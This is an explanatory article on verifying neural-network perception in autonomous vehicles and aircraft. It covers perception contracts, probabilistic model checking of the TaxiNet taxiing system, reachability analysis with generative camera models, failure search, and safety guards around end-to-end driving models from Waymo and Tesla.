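Hsieh and colleagues wrote such a contract in 2022 for a simulated electric vehicle that drives at 2.8 metres per second and finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. They divided the possible offsets and headings into as many as 160 regions. In each region, they used regression to find the network's average bias, then computed the largest circle of outputs around that average that was still safe.

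They checked the result with a program analysis tool called CBMC, which verified that the controller's C code preserves the invariant when the contract replaces the network. This check matters because code can differ from the equations behind it. For example, the steering formula divides by the car's speed, so the code has to avoid dividing by zero.

The researchers could only measure conformance to the contract, so they collected at least 300 images per region and counted how often the network's output fell inside the circle. With 90% confidence, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. The measured share was over 90% in several of the smallest regions, but very low where the car was near the edge and pointing outwards.

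Circles are a crude shape, and they leave out many outputs that would be harmless. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, use decision trees instead, which can describe more complicated sets. Their program works in a loop:

1. It takes images with a known true state, runs the network on them and labels each estimate as safe or unsafe to act on.
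2. A learning algorithm proposes a decision tree that accepts all the safe examples and rejects the unsafe ones.
3. A constraint solver called Gurobi searches for an estimate that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the program adds it to the unsafe examples and returns to step 2.

They applied the method to the same vehicle and network. They used 24,144 simulated images from three types of road, by day and at dawn. They relaxed the invariant to let small tracking errors grow as far as a threshold, and let the speed vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second. With the more detailed of their two sets of features, the program found a contract for all 40 regions of the lane.

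However, in ten of the 40 regions, some of the training images already made the controller break the invariant, for instance when the car was at the edge of the road and facing away from the lane. The contracts for those regions include only the safe images, so they describe a requirement for perception that LaneNet does not meet.

Astorga and colleagues then tested the contracts on 800 new 20-second simulated drives. With the relaxed invariant, the contracts correctly separated safe estimates from unsafe ones 99.9% of the time in regions where all the training images had been safe. In the other regions, they were right 80% to 89% of the time. These figures measure how accurately the contracts sort estimates, not how often the network conforms.

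A contract can also reveal errors that a test drive would miss. In one image, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. The contract rejects this estimate at any speed. The mistake breaks the invariant only at higher speeds, so someone watching the car at low speed would notice nothing wrong.

The correctness proof also has a gap. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns false counterexamples. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract when Gurobi found no genuine ones, but acknowledged that they had not strictly proved it safe. A more powerful solver might close this gap, though no solver can determine whether the perception module conforms to the contract.

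### Narrowing the conditions until the proof succeeds

Sometimes no contract meets both conditions, because perception is too poor in some of the environments the contract has to cover. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) handle this by reducing the range of environments. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. To land safely, the aircraft has to stay inside a series of shrinking rectangles.

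The environment has two parameters, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. The algorithm first learns a contract that covers a chosen share of perception's outputs, here 90%. It then computes every position the aircraft could reach if perception gave any output the contract allows. There are three possible results:

- If all those positions are inside the rectangles, the contract is correct and the algorithm stops.
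- If at some moment they are all outside, it reports a counterexample.
- If only some are outside, it splits the set of starting positions in two, removes light conditions in which perception does badly, learns a new contract and tries again.

For one set of starting positions, the algorithm succeeded after 12 rounds. The final contract covered 92.4% of the sampled outputs. All 30 random test landings in the remaining light conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 landings in the excluded conditions were unsafe. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 test landings from there failed.

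Some of the excluded conditions were in nearly normal daylight, where glare at certain sun angles washed out the runway and perception failed. At the same sun angles, perception worked in dimmer light. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could have missed this.

The proof does not quite cover the successful landings. It requires every output to fall within the contract, and in the 30 test landings about 410 of 30,000 outputs did not, or nearly 14 per landing. One aircraft left the region the algorithm had computed, though it stayed within the safety limits. The landings were safe partly because a few bad estimates among many good ones seldom do much harm, which the proof does not take into account. Thirty successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

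Li and colleagues got a similar result with a drone that flies through gates, though its perception was so erratic that they aimed for only 70% conformance. All 20 test flights in the approved conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 in the excluded conditions failed. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to prove that a vehicle settles on its intended path, and also uses it to find the conditions in which a system works.

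For a car, such an analysis would produce a list of conditions in which it may drive itself. The car would then need to detect when it is leaving those conditions, for example when it turns a corner into low sun.

### Running the contract backwards

A contract says which outputs are acceptable for a given true state. A car on the road has the opposite problem, because it knows the output and not the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra therefore invert the contract in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. For each output, the inverse contract gives all the true states that could have produced it:

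*M*⁻¹(*ŝ*) = all states *s* for which *ŝ* is in *M*(*s*)

The software picks the most dangerous state in this set and passes it to the controller as if perception had reported it. Suppose a contract allows reported distances to be wrong by up to 10% of the true distance, and perception reports a car 50 metres ahead. The true distance is then between 45.5 and 55.6 metres, and the controller acts on 45.5 metres.

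Miao and co-authors prove that this keeps the car safe if perception conforms to the contract and if any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. The second assumption is reasonable for distance, since braking that is hard enough for a car 45 metres ahead is also hard enough for one 55 metres ahead. It is doubtful for steering, because if the car could be at either edge of its lane, the steering command that keeps it in the lane at one edge would take it out of the lane at the other.

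To get the inverse contract, they trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of a single one, on 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs, rather than deriving it from a proved contract. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) had earlier learned sets of this kind that contain the true value with high probability, in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*.

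The method was tested on adaptive cruise control in the CARLA simulator. The car follows another vehicle, keeps to its lane, and applies the RSS formula when there is a risk of collision. Combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios.

| Source of the scene state | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True state from the simulator | 54 |
| Neural networks | 9 |
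| Neural networks with correction | 42 |

The networks alone were safe only in clear weather. The other 45 scenarios were in rain and fog that the researchers chose for being extreme, and the correction made 33 of them safe. This 73% success rate applies to very bad weather and is weak evidence of how well the correction works in ordinary driving.

The corrected car took 2.8% longer on average to finish than a car with perfect perception. The delay was about the same in clear weather, because the correction network receives only the distances and angles that perception outputs. If those values are the same in fog and in sunshine, so is the correction.

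The researchers traced all 12 remaining failures to non-conformance, where the true state was outside the set given by the inverse contract. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The choice of controller also mattered. With one of the three, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe, while with another it made only 6 safe, on the same tracks and in the same weather. Some controllers evidently tolerate a broken contract better than others. The theorem doesn't cover this difference because it applies only when the contract holds.

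The experiments provide less evidence about vehicles that perception misses completely. In principle, the inverse contract for "no vehicle ahead" would have to include every state in which the network overlooks a vehicle. If the network sometimes overlooks a nearby vehicle in fog, the corrected car would have to brake on every empty road.

### Whether anyone can prove conformance

Proving conformance would require a mathematical description of every image the camera might record in each true state. Researchers have managed this for narrow cases. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) gives guaranteed error bounds for a camera's position relative to a known flat target. This works because the target's exact appearance is known, so its image from any angle can be calculated. No one has such a description of all the cars, pedestrians and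 worn lane markings on public roads.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a three-dimensional model of a scene, which software can build from photographs. It computes the darkest and brightest value each pixel could take as the camera moves through a range of positions, such as 10 centimetres sideways. A verification tool could then check a network against every image within those ranges at once. Any proof would apply only to the modelled scene, so it would not cover a puddle absent from the photographs.

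The alternative is to make the statistics more rigorous. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one. In the simplest form of the technique, an engineer records the largest perception error in each of 999 test drives and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The largest error in the next drive then has at least a 99% chance of being no greater than the 990th value. This holds whatever the distribution of errors, as long as the new drive comes from the same mix of conditions as the test drives.

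Geng and colleagues compute separate bounds for different regions of the state space because errors depend on what the vehicle is doing. For example, images may blur at high speed. The result resembles a contract that holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty. But a 1% chance of leaving the bounds on each drive is very high for a car, and lowering it to one in a billion would take about a billion test drives.

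### The list of environmental factors

A contract holds only for the environments it covers, so someone has to decide what counts as part of the environment. The lane-keeping studies varied the road type and the light, and the landing study varied the brightness and the sun's angle. Miao and co-authors rely on experts to name the factors that matter most. Hsieh and colleagues admit that in a real system engineers may not know all the factors, that these may change during a drive, and that no one knows exactly how they affect the image.

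Such a list cannot be complete enough to support a proof, because it would have to include a scratched lens, fresh tar over old lane markings and things nobody has thought of. Even the known factors soon have too many combinations to test. Ten factors with ten levels each have ten billion combinations, and the glare in the landing study shows that combinations matter.

Sampling recordings of real roads avoids part of the problem, because a recording includes the effects of whatever influenced the image, even if nobody had listed it. But few recordings contain rare factors, and the measured conformance applies only to the mix of conditions in the recordings. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating their measure as the probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how their sample relates to the conditions in which the car will drive.

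Road data also needs a reliable record of the true state. Astorga and colleagues suggest driving in places with enough extra sensors to measure the car's actual position. That is practical on a test track, but unexpected environmental factors are least likely to occur there.

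## Verifying the whole loop with the network in it

A perception contract keeps the network out of the proof, so someone has to measure how often the network satisfies the contract. Another approach is to include the network, or a stand-in for it, in the analysis and calculate how likely the whole system is to fail. Tools that verify a neural network by itself cannot do this because, as *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes, they analyse how the network's outputs depend on its inputs in isolation from the rest of the system.

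These tools also lack a specification to check, because nobody can define a pedestrian or a lane in terms of pixels. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* adds that software engineers need such specifications for unit tests and modular design as well as for proofs. Size is also a problem. Verification tools can handle a controller with a few layers and a handful of numbers as input, but a perception network can have millions of parameters and takes whole images.

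Even a proof covering every individual image would not show how the network's errors affect the vehicle over time. The vehicle acts on each estimate, and its action changes the next image. A wrong estimate may be harmless once but take the vehicle off the road if it recurs ten times in a row. An error can also move the vehicle to a place where the network performs worse.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

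Boeing built an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the line, or becomes hard to manoeuvre by turning more than 35 degrees from it.

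They replaced the camera and the network with tables of error probabilities. They divided the taxiway into five positions, each 3.2 metres wide, and the possible headings into left, straight and right, which gives 15 states. Then they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers. This is the row for an aircraft that is pointing straight ahead:

| TaxiNet's estimate | All images | Images that pass a runtime check |
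|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 4,025 (72.7%) |
| Turned left | 2,139 (30.4%) | 1,388 (25.1%) |
| Turned right | 148 (2.1%) | 125 (2.3%) |

With these tables, the loop becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each one to each other one. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight. The most likely way for it to leave the taxiway within three moves is as follows:

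1. TaxiNet reports that the aircraft has turned left, so the controller steers right. Together with other errors that have the same effect, this has a probability of 26.6%. The aircraft is now one position to the right and pointing right.
2. The controller should steer back, but with a probability of 19.9% the estimates make it hold its course. The aircraft moves to the position furthest right.
3. The controller again holds its course, with a probability of 17.2%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

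Multiplying the three gives 0.9%. A model checker, here a program called PRISM, adds up the probabilities of all such paths, and took less than a tenth of a second for one of the longest journeys in the study. The published model gives these results for an aircraft that starts centred and straight:

| Outcome | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Off the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
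| Turned too far within 3 moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Off the taxiway within 29 moves | 21% | 14% |
| Turned too far within 29 moves | 25% | 13% |

With perfect perception, all of these would be zero. In the model, one error also makes another more likely, because each tends to take the aircraft somewhere TaxiNet is less accurate. TaxiNet identifies the position correctly in 84% of images taken on the centre line, but in only 36% of those taken at the far right and 25% at the far left. Its overall accuracy of 62% does not show this difference. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the difference arises because the training images mainly show an aircraft following the line.

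The model is too coarse for its percentages to serve as a forecast for the real aircraft. In the model, a single wrong turn moves the aircraft sideways by a whole position, and an aircraft 1.7 metres from the line counts the same as one 4.7 metres away.

### What the runtime check adds

The check uses values from inside TaxiNet's last layers. A learning algorithm had found combinations of these values associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees in a separate set of 5,554 images. If a new image produces one of these combinations, the system discards the image and takes another. It aborts after ten failures in a row.

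In the test data, 82.1% of the images passed. If each image independently has a 17.9% chance of failing, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But consecutive images of the same taxiway look alike, so a shadow that makes one image fail will probably make the next one fail too, and the aircraft will stop far more often than the model predicts.

The probabilities in the tables are estimates. Only 398 images show the aircraft at the far left, and TaxiNet placed it in the centre in 152 of them. That is 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 43%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to include this uncertainty in the final result, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The resulting intervals were narrower with the runtime check than without it.

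The calculation was too slow to go beyond three moves within two hours. Even getting that far required treating every error that never occurred in the data as impossible. For example, when an aircraft was at the far right of the taxiway, TaxiNet never placed it on the left side. With 629 images, this shows only that the probability of that error is below about 0.5%. Leaving such errors out made very little difference in the one small case where the results with and without them could be compared.

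### Separate tables for separate conditions

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They built a Markov chain for each condition and calculated the worst-case probability of failure over two stretches of 20 moves each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

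| Light on the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table gives a result that is far too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. To get separate figures, an engineer must name the conditions in advance and collect images for each. The method also assumes that the light changes abruptly between stretches, so it does not model a gradual dusk. But a computer can summarise all the conditions in about 80 seconds in total, then combine the summaries into a journey of any length almost instantly.

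When the order of conditions isn't known in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a requirement on the aircraft's state at the start of each stretch. If the requirement is met, any kind of stretch must fail with probability at most *ε*, and otherwise end with the requirement still met. Then *k* stretches in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*. For bright and dark stretches, they found a requirement with an *ε* of 30.6%, so the bound for five stretches is 84%, which is valid but too loose to be much use.

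Watson and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated race car based on F1Tenth, a competition for small autonomous cars. A network estimates the car's state from 21 lidar measurements. On straight segments *ε* is zero, so the car can drive any number without failing. For four segments that can each be straight or a right turn, the rule gives an upper limit of 43% on the probability of failure. Direct calculation gives between 7% and 21% for four right turns, depending on the starting conditions, and at least 34% for four left turns. The analysis assumes that the car always has the correct segment type, and the researchers advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt".

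### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A table of averages can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose one entry covers all obstacles between 20 and 30 metres away, and the detector finds 99% of those at 20 metres but only 81% at 30. The entry might be 90%, which is too high for a car that has to start braking at 29 metres.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, therefore give each table entry a range that allows for limited data and for variation within the entry. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting model does not overstate safety. In tests on an emergency braking system in the CARLA driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11, their model was conservative, while simpler tables were not. The proof still depends on labelled data from the conditions in which the car will drive.

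In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address changes in those conditions. They use data from one environment to build a model with ranges for the error probabilities, and a model checker calculates the lowest probability of success those ranges allow. They then collect labelled data in a new environment and estimate how likely the true error probabilities there are to fall within the ranges. This gives a two-part statement, such as "with 70% confidence that the model fits this environment, the system succeeds at least 58% of the time". Engineers no longer have to assume that the two environments are the same, but they have to collect more data and accept a weaker guarantee.

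The main test was a simulated agent that moves towards a target in a 12-by-12 square and can only estimate where the target is. The guaranteed probability of success was 58%, though the agent succeeded in every test run in the original environment. The confidence that the model fitted was between 65% and 78% for four new data sets from that environment, and zero for ten environments in which the estimates were systematically off.

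Those ten were easy to recognise, because even the mildest cut the success rate to about 50%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether these were inside the model's ranges. A car maker would care most about small shifts, such as one that raises the failure rate from one in a million to one in a thousand.

The theorem applies to the most conservative version of the method, which takes the lowest confidence found in any state. The experiments used the median, a more lenient measure, so the model may fit much worse in up to half of the states.

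The result also depends on how finely the engineer divides the space. In one comparison, reducing the tiles from 1.0 to 0.5 units wide raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. Smaller tiles make the model larger, and Peper and colleagues name scalability as the method's most obvious limitation. Their other test was mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. They verified a 99.9% chance of success for a car starting near the goal at top speed.

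### A generative model in place of the camera

An error table leaves out the images. To analyse the network itself, an engineer needs a mathematical description of the images it will receive. A generative model, which is another neural network that generates the camera image for a given state, can provide one. Researchers did this for the taxiing aircraft in 2022, but their model varied the images with random noise that had no physical meaning.

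In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead vary the images through a few physical quantities, such as lighting, so that a proof covers a definite range of conditions. In their driving example, a car in the CARLA simulator has to stop for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the brakes.

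They divided the possible starting distances, up to 60 metres, and speeds, up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. The main tool is reachability analysis, which follows a whole cell at once:

1. Calculate limits on every image the camera model could produce from any state in the cell, in any of the allowed conditions.
2. From these, calculate limits on the distance estimates and then on the braking commands.
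3. Calculate every state the car could be in a twentieth of a second later.
4. Repeat for about 12 seconds. If none of the states is a collision and the car always reaches its goal, the cell is safe.

The limits are always somewhat too wide and get wider with every step, so a safe cell can remain undecided. Akinwande and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting cells into smaller parts and also working backwards from the collision.

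| Camera model and method | Safe cells | Cells with a failure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, best earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

In about nine out of ten failing cells, the simulated car starts too close and too fast to stop in time even with perfect perception, because it can brake at no more than 7.9 metres per second squared.

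The greyscale analysis took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, even with tiny images and one stationary obstacle. More accurate networks are harder to verify. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues compared a simple perception network with a larger one that uses attention, a common component of modern networks. In ten hours they verified 120 cells with the simple network and 10 with the larger one, although the larger network's distance errors were less than half as big.

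The proof applies to the camera model, and no theorem connects that model to a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained the model on simulated images and could only measure how closely the images it generated matched other images from the same simulator.

Geng and colleagues combine reachability analysis with their statistical bounds on perception error, so they do not need an image model. They have applied this method to mountain car and to a tenth-scale racing car with lidar.

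### Between the test images

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, verified small networks that steer a car directly from camera images. The car drives at a constant 32 km/h on two simulated roads in CARLA. At points along each road, they rendered the same view in clear weather, in fog, at night and in low sun. They calculated limits on the steering angle for every blend of the clear image with one of the others.

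Some of the worst cases were at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. On a main road in a town, a network trained only in clear weather seemed safe in full fog, with an average steering error of 69% of the tolerance, but at a blend of 41% fog the error was just above the tolerance. In low sun, the error was 37% of the tolerance at full strength but 187% at a blend of 60%. When Ghalan and colleagues let this network drive in full fog and full low sun, it left its lane on every lap.

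This is useful evidence about untested conditions, but not a proof about the whole loop. The calculation uses images from fixed points on the road, so it does not account for how the images change as the car drifts. The tolerance depends on how long a steering error lasts, which Ghalan and colleagues estimated from laps on the other road, a highway, in which cars had begun to leave their lanes. A blend of a clear image and a foggy one also may not look like thin fog.

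The method can also be too strict. A network trained in all four conditions kept the car in its lane in fog and at night on the town road, but the method did not certify it for either condition. The calculation lets the fog's strength change from point to point in whatever way is worst for the network, which does not happen in any single test drive.

### Searching for failures

If engineers can't prove that the system is safe, they can search for situations in which it fails. *VERIFAI* (2019) introduced a toolkit that runs many simulations and can use earlier results to choose the next one. In a driving example, it found that a network missed traffic cones when an orange car was behind them, and the self-driving car crashed.

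In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used the toolkit to test TaxiNet in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line and had to get within 1.5 metres of it in ten seconds, then stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and left the runway in 9.1%.

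In the recorded runs, TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and where a crossing runway interrupted the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. When Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true position instead of TaxiNet's estimate. Every run succeeded, so perception had caused all the failures.

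They then retrained TaxiNet on the same number of images, spread more evenly across conditions. With the retrained network, the aircraft met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still failed where the runways crossed.

A search like this needs no error table and no camera model beyond the simulator. One realistic failure is enough to show that something is wrong, however rare the conditions. But a search that finds no failures may still have missed some.

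### Whether the test images represent the road

The probabilities from an error table apply only if the test images resemble the ones the vehicle will encounter. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images for each state are independent samples from the distribution the aircraft will encounter, and that this distribution does not change.

In the results from Watson and colleagues, the same aircraft with the same network fails 3% of the time on a bright journey and 55% of the time on a dark one. A single table gives an average that depends on how many dark images are in the data set.

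The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, as the afternoon shadow shows. Suppose a network misreads 10% of images and three consecutive misreadings take the vehicle off the road. If the errors are independent, the chance that any three consecutive images are all misread is 1 in 1,000. If all the errors come from a shadow that covers a tenth of the route, the chance is close to 1 in 10. A Markov chain built from a single table gives the lower figure because it samples the error independently at each step. Using a separate table for each condition helps, but only for the conditions the engineer has distinguished.

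Reachability analysis with a generative model of the camera covers the worst combination of conditions at every step, so it does not depend on how often each condition occurs. It does assume that the model can produce every image that matters. If the model was never trained on wet roads with reflections, the proof does not cover them.

### From a taxiway to a city street

The taxiing aircraft is a much easier case than a car in a city. It follows a single line, and the analysis includes no other traffic. The network always has something to measure, so it cannot make the most serious error on a road, missing a pedestrian or vehicle completely. If the images keep failing the runtime check, the aircraft can stop, but stopping is riskier for a car in traffic.

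The size of the model is a more basic problem. The aircraft has 15 states, and the tables for them took 11,108 images, or about 740 per state. Suppose a car distinguishes 100 positions and five speeds for each vehicle around it. One vehicle then has 500 possible states, and ten vehicles together have about 10²⁷, too many to collect images for. An engineer could treat each vehicle separately, as RSS does, which would reduce the number to 500. But whether the car detects one vehicle often depends on whether another is blocking its view, and separate tables would leave that out.

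The error rates also have to be far lower than those in the taxiing study, which are measured in percent. The RSS paper's target is one accident per billion hours. Showing that even one error rate in a table is below one in a million would take about three million independent images without that error.

The road studies from 2026 still cover situations much simpler than city traffic. Akinwande and colleagues verified braking for one stationary obstacle, and Ghalan and colleagues verified steering at low speed, both in simulation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that formal verification of large driving networks is much less developed than benchmark testing. The braking study is the most relevant to a rule layer, because stopping for a stationary obstacle is a special case of the following-distance rule. However, a learned network controls the brakes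 in that study. Replacing it with an explicit rule would leave perception as the only learned part to verify.

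## What changes when one network drives end to end

A following-distance rule needs a gap and a speed. A modular system computes both before planning, but an end-to-end model can go from camera images to steering commands without computing either.

In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) trace end-to-end driving back to Alvinn, a 1989 project. The approach became practical for city streets only when companies could train on millions of hours of driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), released in 2024, as the turning point, because a single network replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code.

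"End to end" describes how a system is trained more than how many parts it has. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said in a March 2025 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

### Why developers joined the modules together

In early self-driving systems, programmers decided what to record about each object, and the planner received nothing else. For a vehicle, they might record its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI in December 2025 that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. Waymo researchers had published an alternative in 2024, in which a network learns which numbers to store about each object. For a pedestrian, the numbers might encode the position of the head, arms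 and legs, which could help predict whether the person is about to step into the road.

Some dangers do not appear in a list of positions and speeds. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. If the lanes around it are clear, a distance rule would let the car drive past, while a network that interprets the whole scene can signal that the car should turn round.

A modular chain also passes perception's errors on to prediction and planning, which cannot correct them. Joint training computes gradients, which measure how each parameter in the chain contributed to the error in the final driving decision, and uses them to adjust all the parameters together. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes an October 2025 post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, saying that the gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs".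 Perception then improves at whatever matters for driving, but the training does not require any value inside the network to represent a specific quantity, such as the distance in metres to the car ahead.

Maintenance was another reason to switch to a single network. Waymo said in August 2026 that separate networks for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights had turned into "modular spaghetti", too tangled to maintain at scale. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that engineers could spend years writing special cases for rare situations that human drivers handle by intuition.

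The last reason is that an end-to-end model can learn from recordings of driving, with the driver's steering and braking as the labels, whereas a perception network usually learns from labelled images. Moments when a human takes over from the system provide more examples with little extra effort. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet drives the equivalent of 500 years, or about 4.4 million hours, every day. After a network has learned to imitate good drivers, developers typically improve its handling of rare situations with reinforcement learning, which rewards safe and smooth behaviour.

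Engineers still write rules by hand when they train an end-to-end network. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz point out that Tesla had to remove "rolling stops", where drivers pass a stop sign without fully stopping, from its training data so that the network would not copy them. Engineers had to write a rule to find those recordings, and a bug in such a rule may be harder to find than one in the car's software. They can also turn the following-distance formula into a training penalty. This makes short gaps less common, but only a check in the car can rule out a command that would lead to one.

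### What a guard can still check

Suppose an end-to-end model plans to hold 25 metres per second for the next three seconds. A guard, which checks the output of a finished driving model, has the car's own speed and the braking rates in the formula. It has no data on whether there is a car ahead, how far away it is or how fast it is going, so it cannot calculate whether the required gap is 50.5 metres, 89.5 metres or zero.

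The guard can still reject a turn too sharp for the speed or a command to accelerate too hard. With a map and satellite positioning, it can also enforce the speed limit and keep the path on the road. None of these checks prevents a collision with another vehicle. In *Compound AI*, a description of General Motors' approach, Agarwal (2026) says that surrounding an end-to-end model with physical limits and traffic rules makes it safer, but its decisions remain hard to interpret and validate.

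### Three sources for the missing scene state

The driving network can output a scene state alongside its plan. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe a network with a shared "backbone" and two "heads", one for the controls and one for the scene state. Training the scene-state head also helps the controls head learn. A tractor appears somewhere in the image much more often than directly in front of the car, so a network trained to report every vehicle learns about tractors long before one blocks its lane.

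The driving head and the scene head share a backbone, so they also share its errors. If the backbone misses a mattress on the road, the driving head plans to continue and the scene head reports an empty lane, so the guard approves the plan. The guard is useful when the network detects an obstacle but still plans badly.

The extra output also may not reflect the reasons for the driving decision. A network can list a pedestrian correctly while its steering depends on something else. Written explanations have the same weakness. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning and plans a path. It reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between the two by 37%, but this figure doesn't show how often they still disagree. Motional, a self-driving company, warns that plain-language explanations can be understandable but inaccurate.

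A separate perception stack gives the guard a scene state computed by other networks, perhaps from other sensors. This stack shares fewer errors with the driving network, but both may have learned from the same faulty labels. As in the voting scheme, the benefit depends on how often both miss the same thing.

A learned checker can work without an explicit scene state by scoring a proposed path directly from sensor data or from another network's internal values. It might recognise the burning vehicle as a danger, which a distance rule cannot. If it reads the driving network's internal values, it shares that network's perception errors. Even with its own sensors, it can have the same blind spots if it was trained on the same recordings. It can also misjudge a scene that it perceives correctly.

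The table compares these arrangements using invented figures. Of every 100 dangerous plans, the driving network makes 60 despite detecting the vehicle ahead and 40 because its backbone missed the vehicle. A separate perception system misses 4 of those 40 vehicles and none of the other 60. When the scene state is right, an explicit rule catches every dangerous plan, while a learned checker misses a quarter of them.

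| Guard | Caught when the driver detected the vehicle (of 60) | Caught when the driver missed it (of 40) | Dangerous plans left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule with the driving network's extra outputs | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Explicit rule with separate perception | 60 | 36 | 4 |
| Learned checker that uses the driver's backbone | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| Learned checker with separate perception | 45 | 27 | 28 |

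If the separate perception instead missed nine in ten of the same vehicles, the explicit rule would leave 36 dangerous plans, hardly fewer than with the extra outputs. The table also omits dangers that no rule covers, where a learned checker has the advantage.

### What the companies have built

Waymo trains its model end to end but rejects a pure end-to-end system. In the design it described in December 2025, one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned internal values. A second, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. A third, the "World Decoder", uses the output of both to predict traffic and plan the car's path. In August 2026, Waymo called its onboard validation layer "non-negotiable" for expanding driverless service safely. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut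 to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety bar. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo because of its long head start.

Waymo calls the validation layer both "independent" and AI-based. It has not disclosed which of the layer's limits are ordinary code and which a network applies, or whether the layer has its own perception. The 2025 description suggests that the layer shares at least some errors with the driver, because the World Decoder both plans paths and produces signals for validating them. Waymo's "Critic", an AI system that looks for bad driving in recordings and simulations, is meant to keep the driver from evaluating its own performance, but it is built on the same foundation model as the driver.

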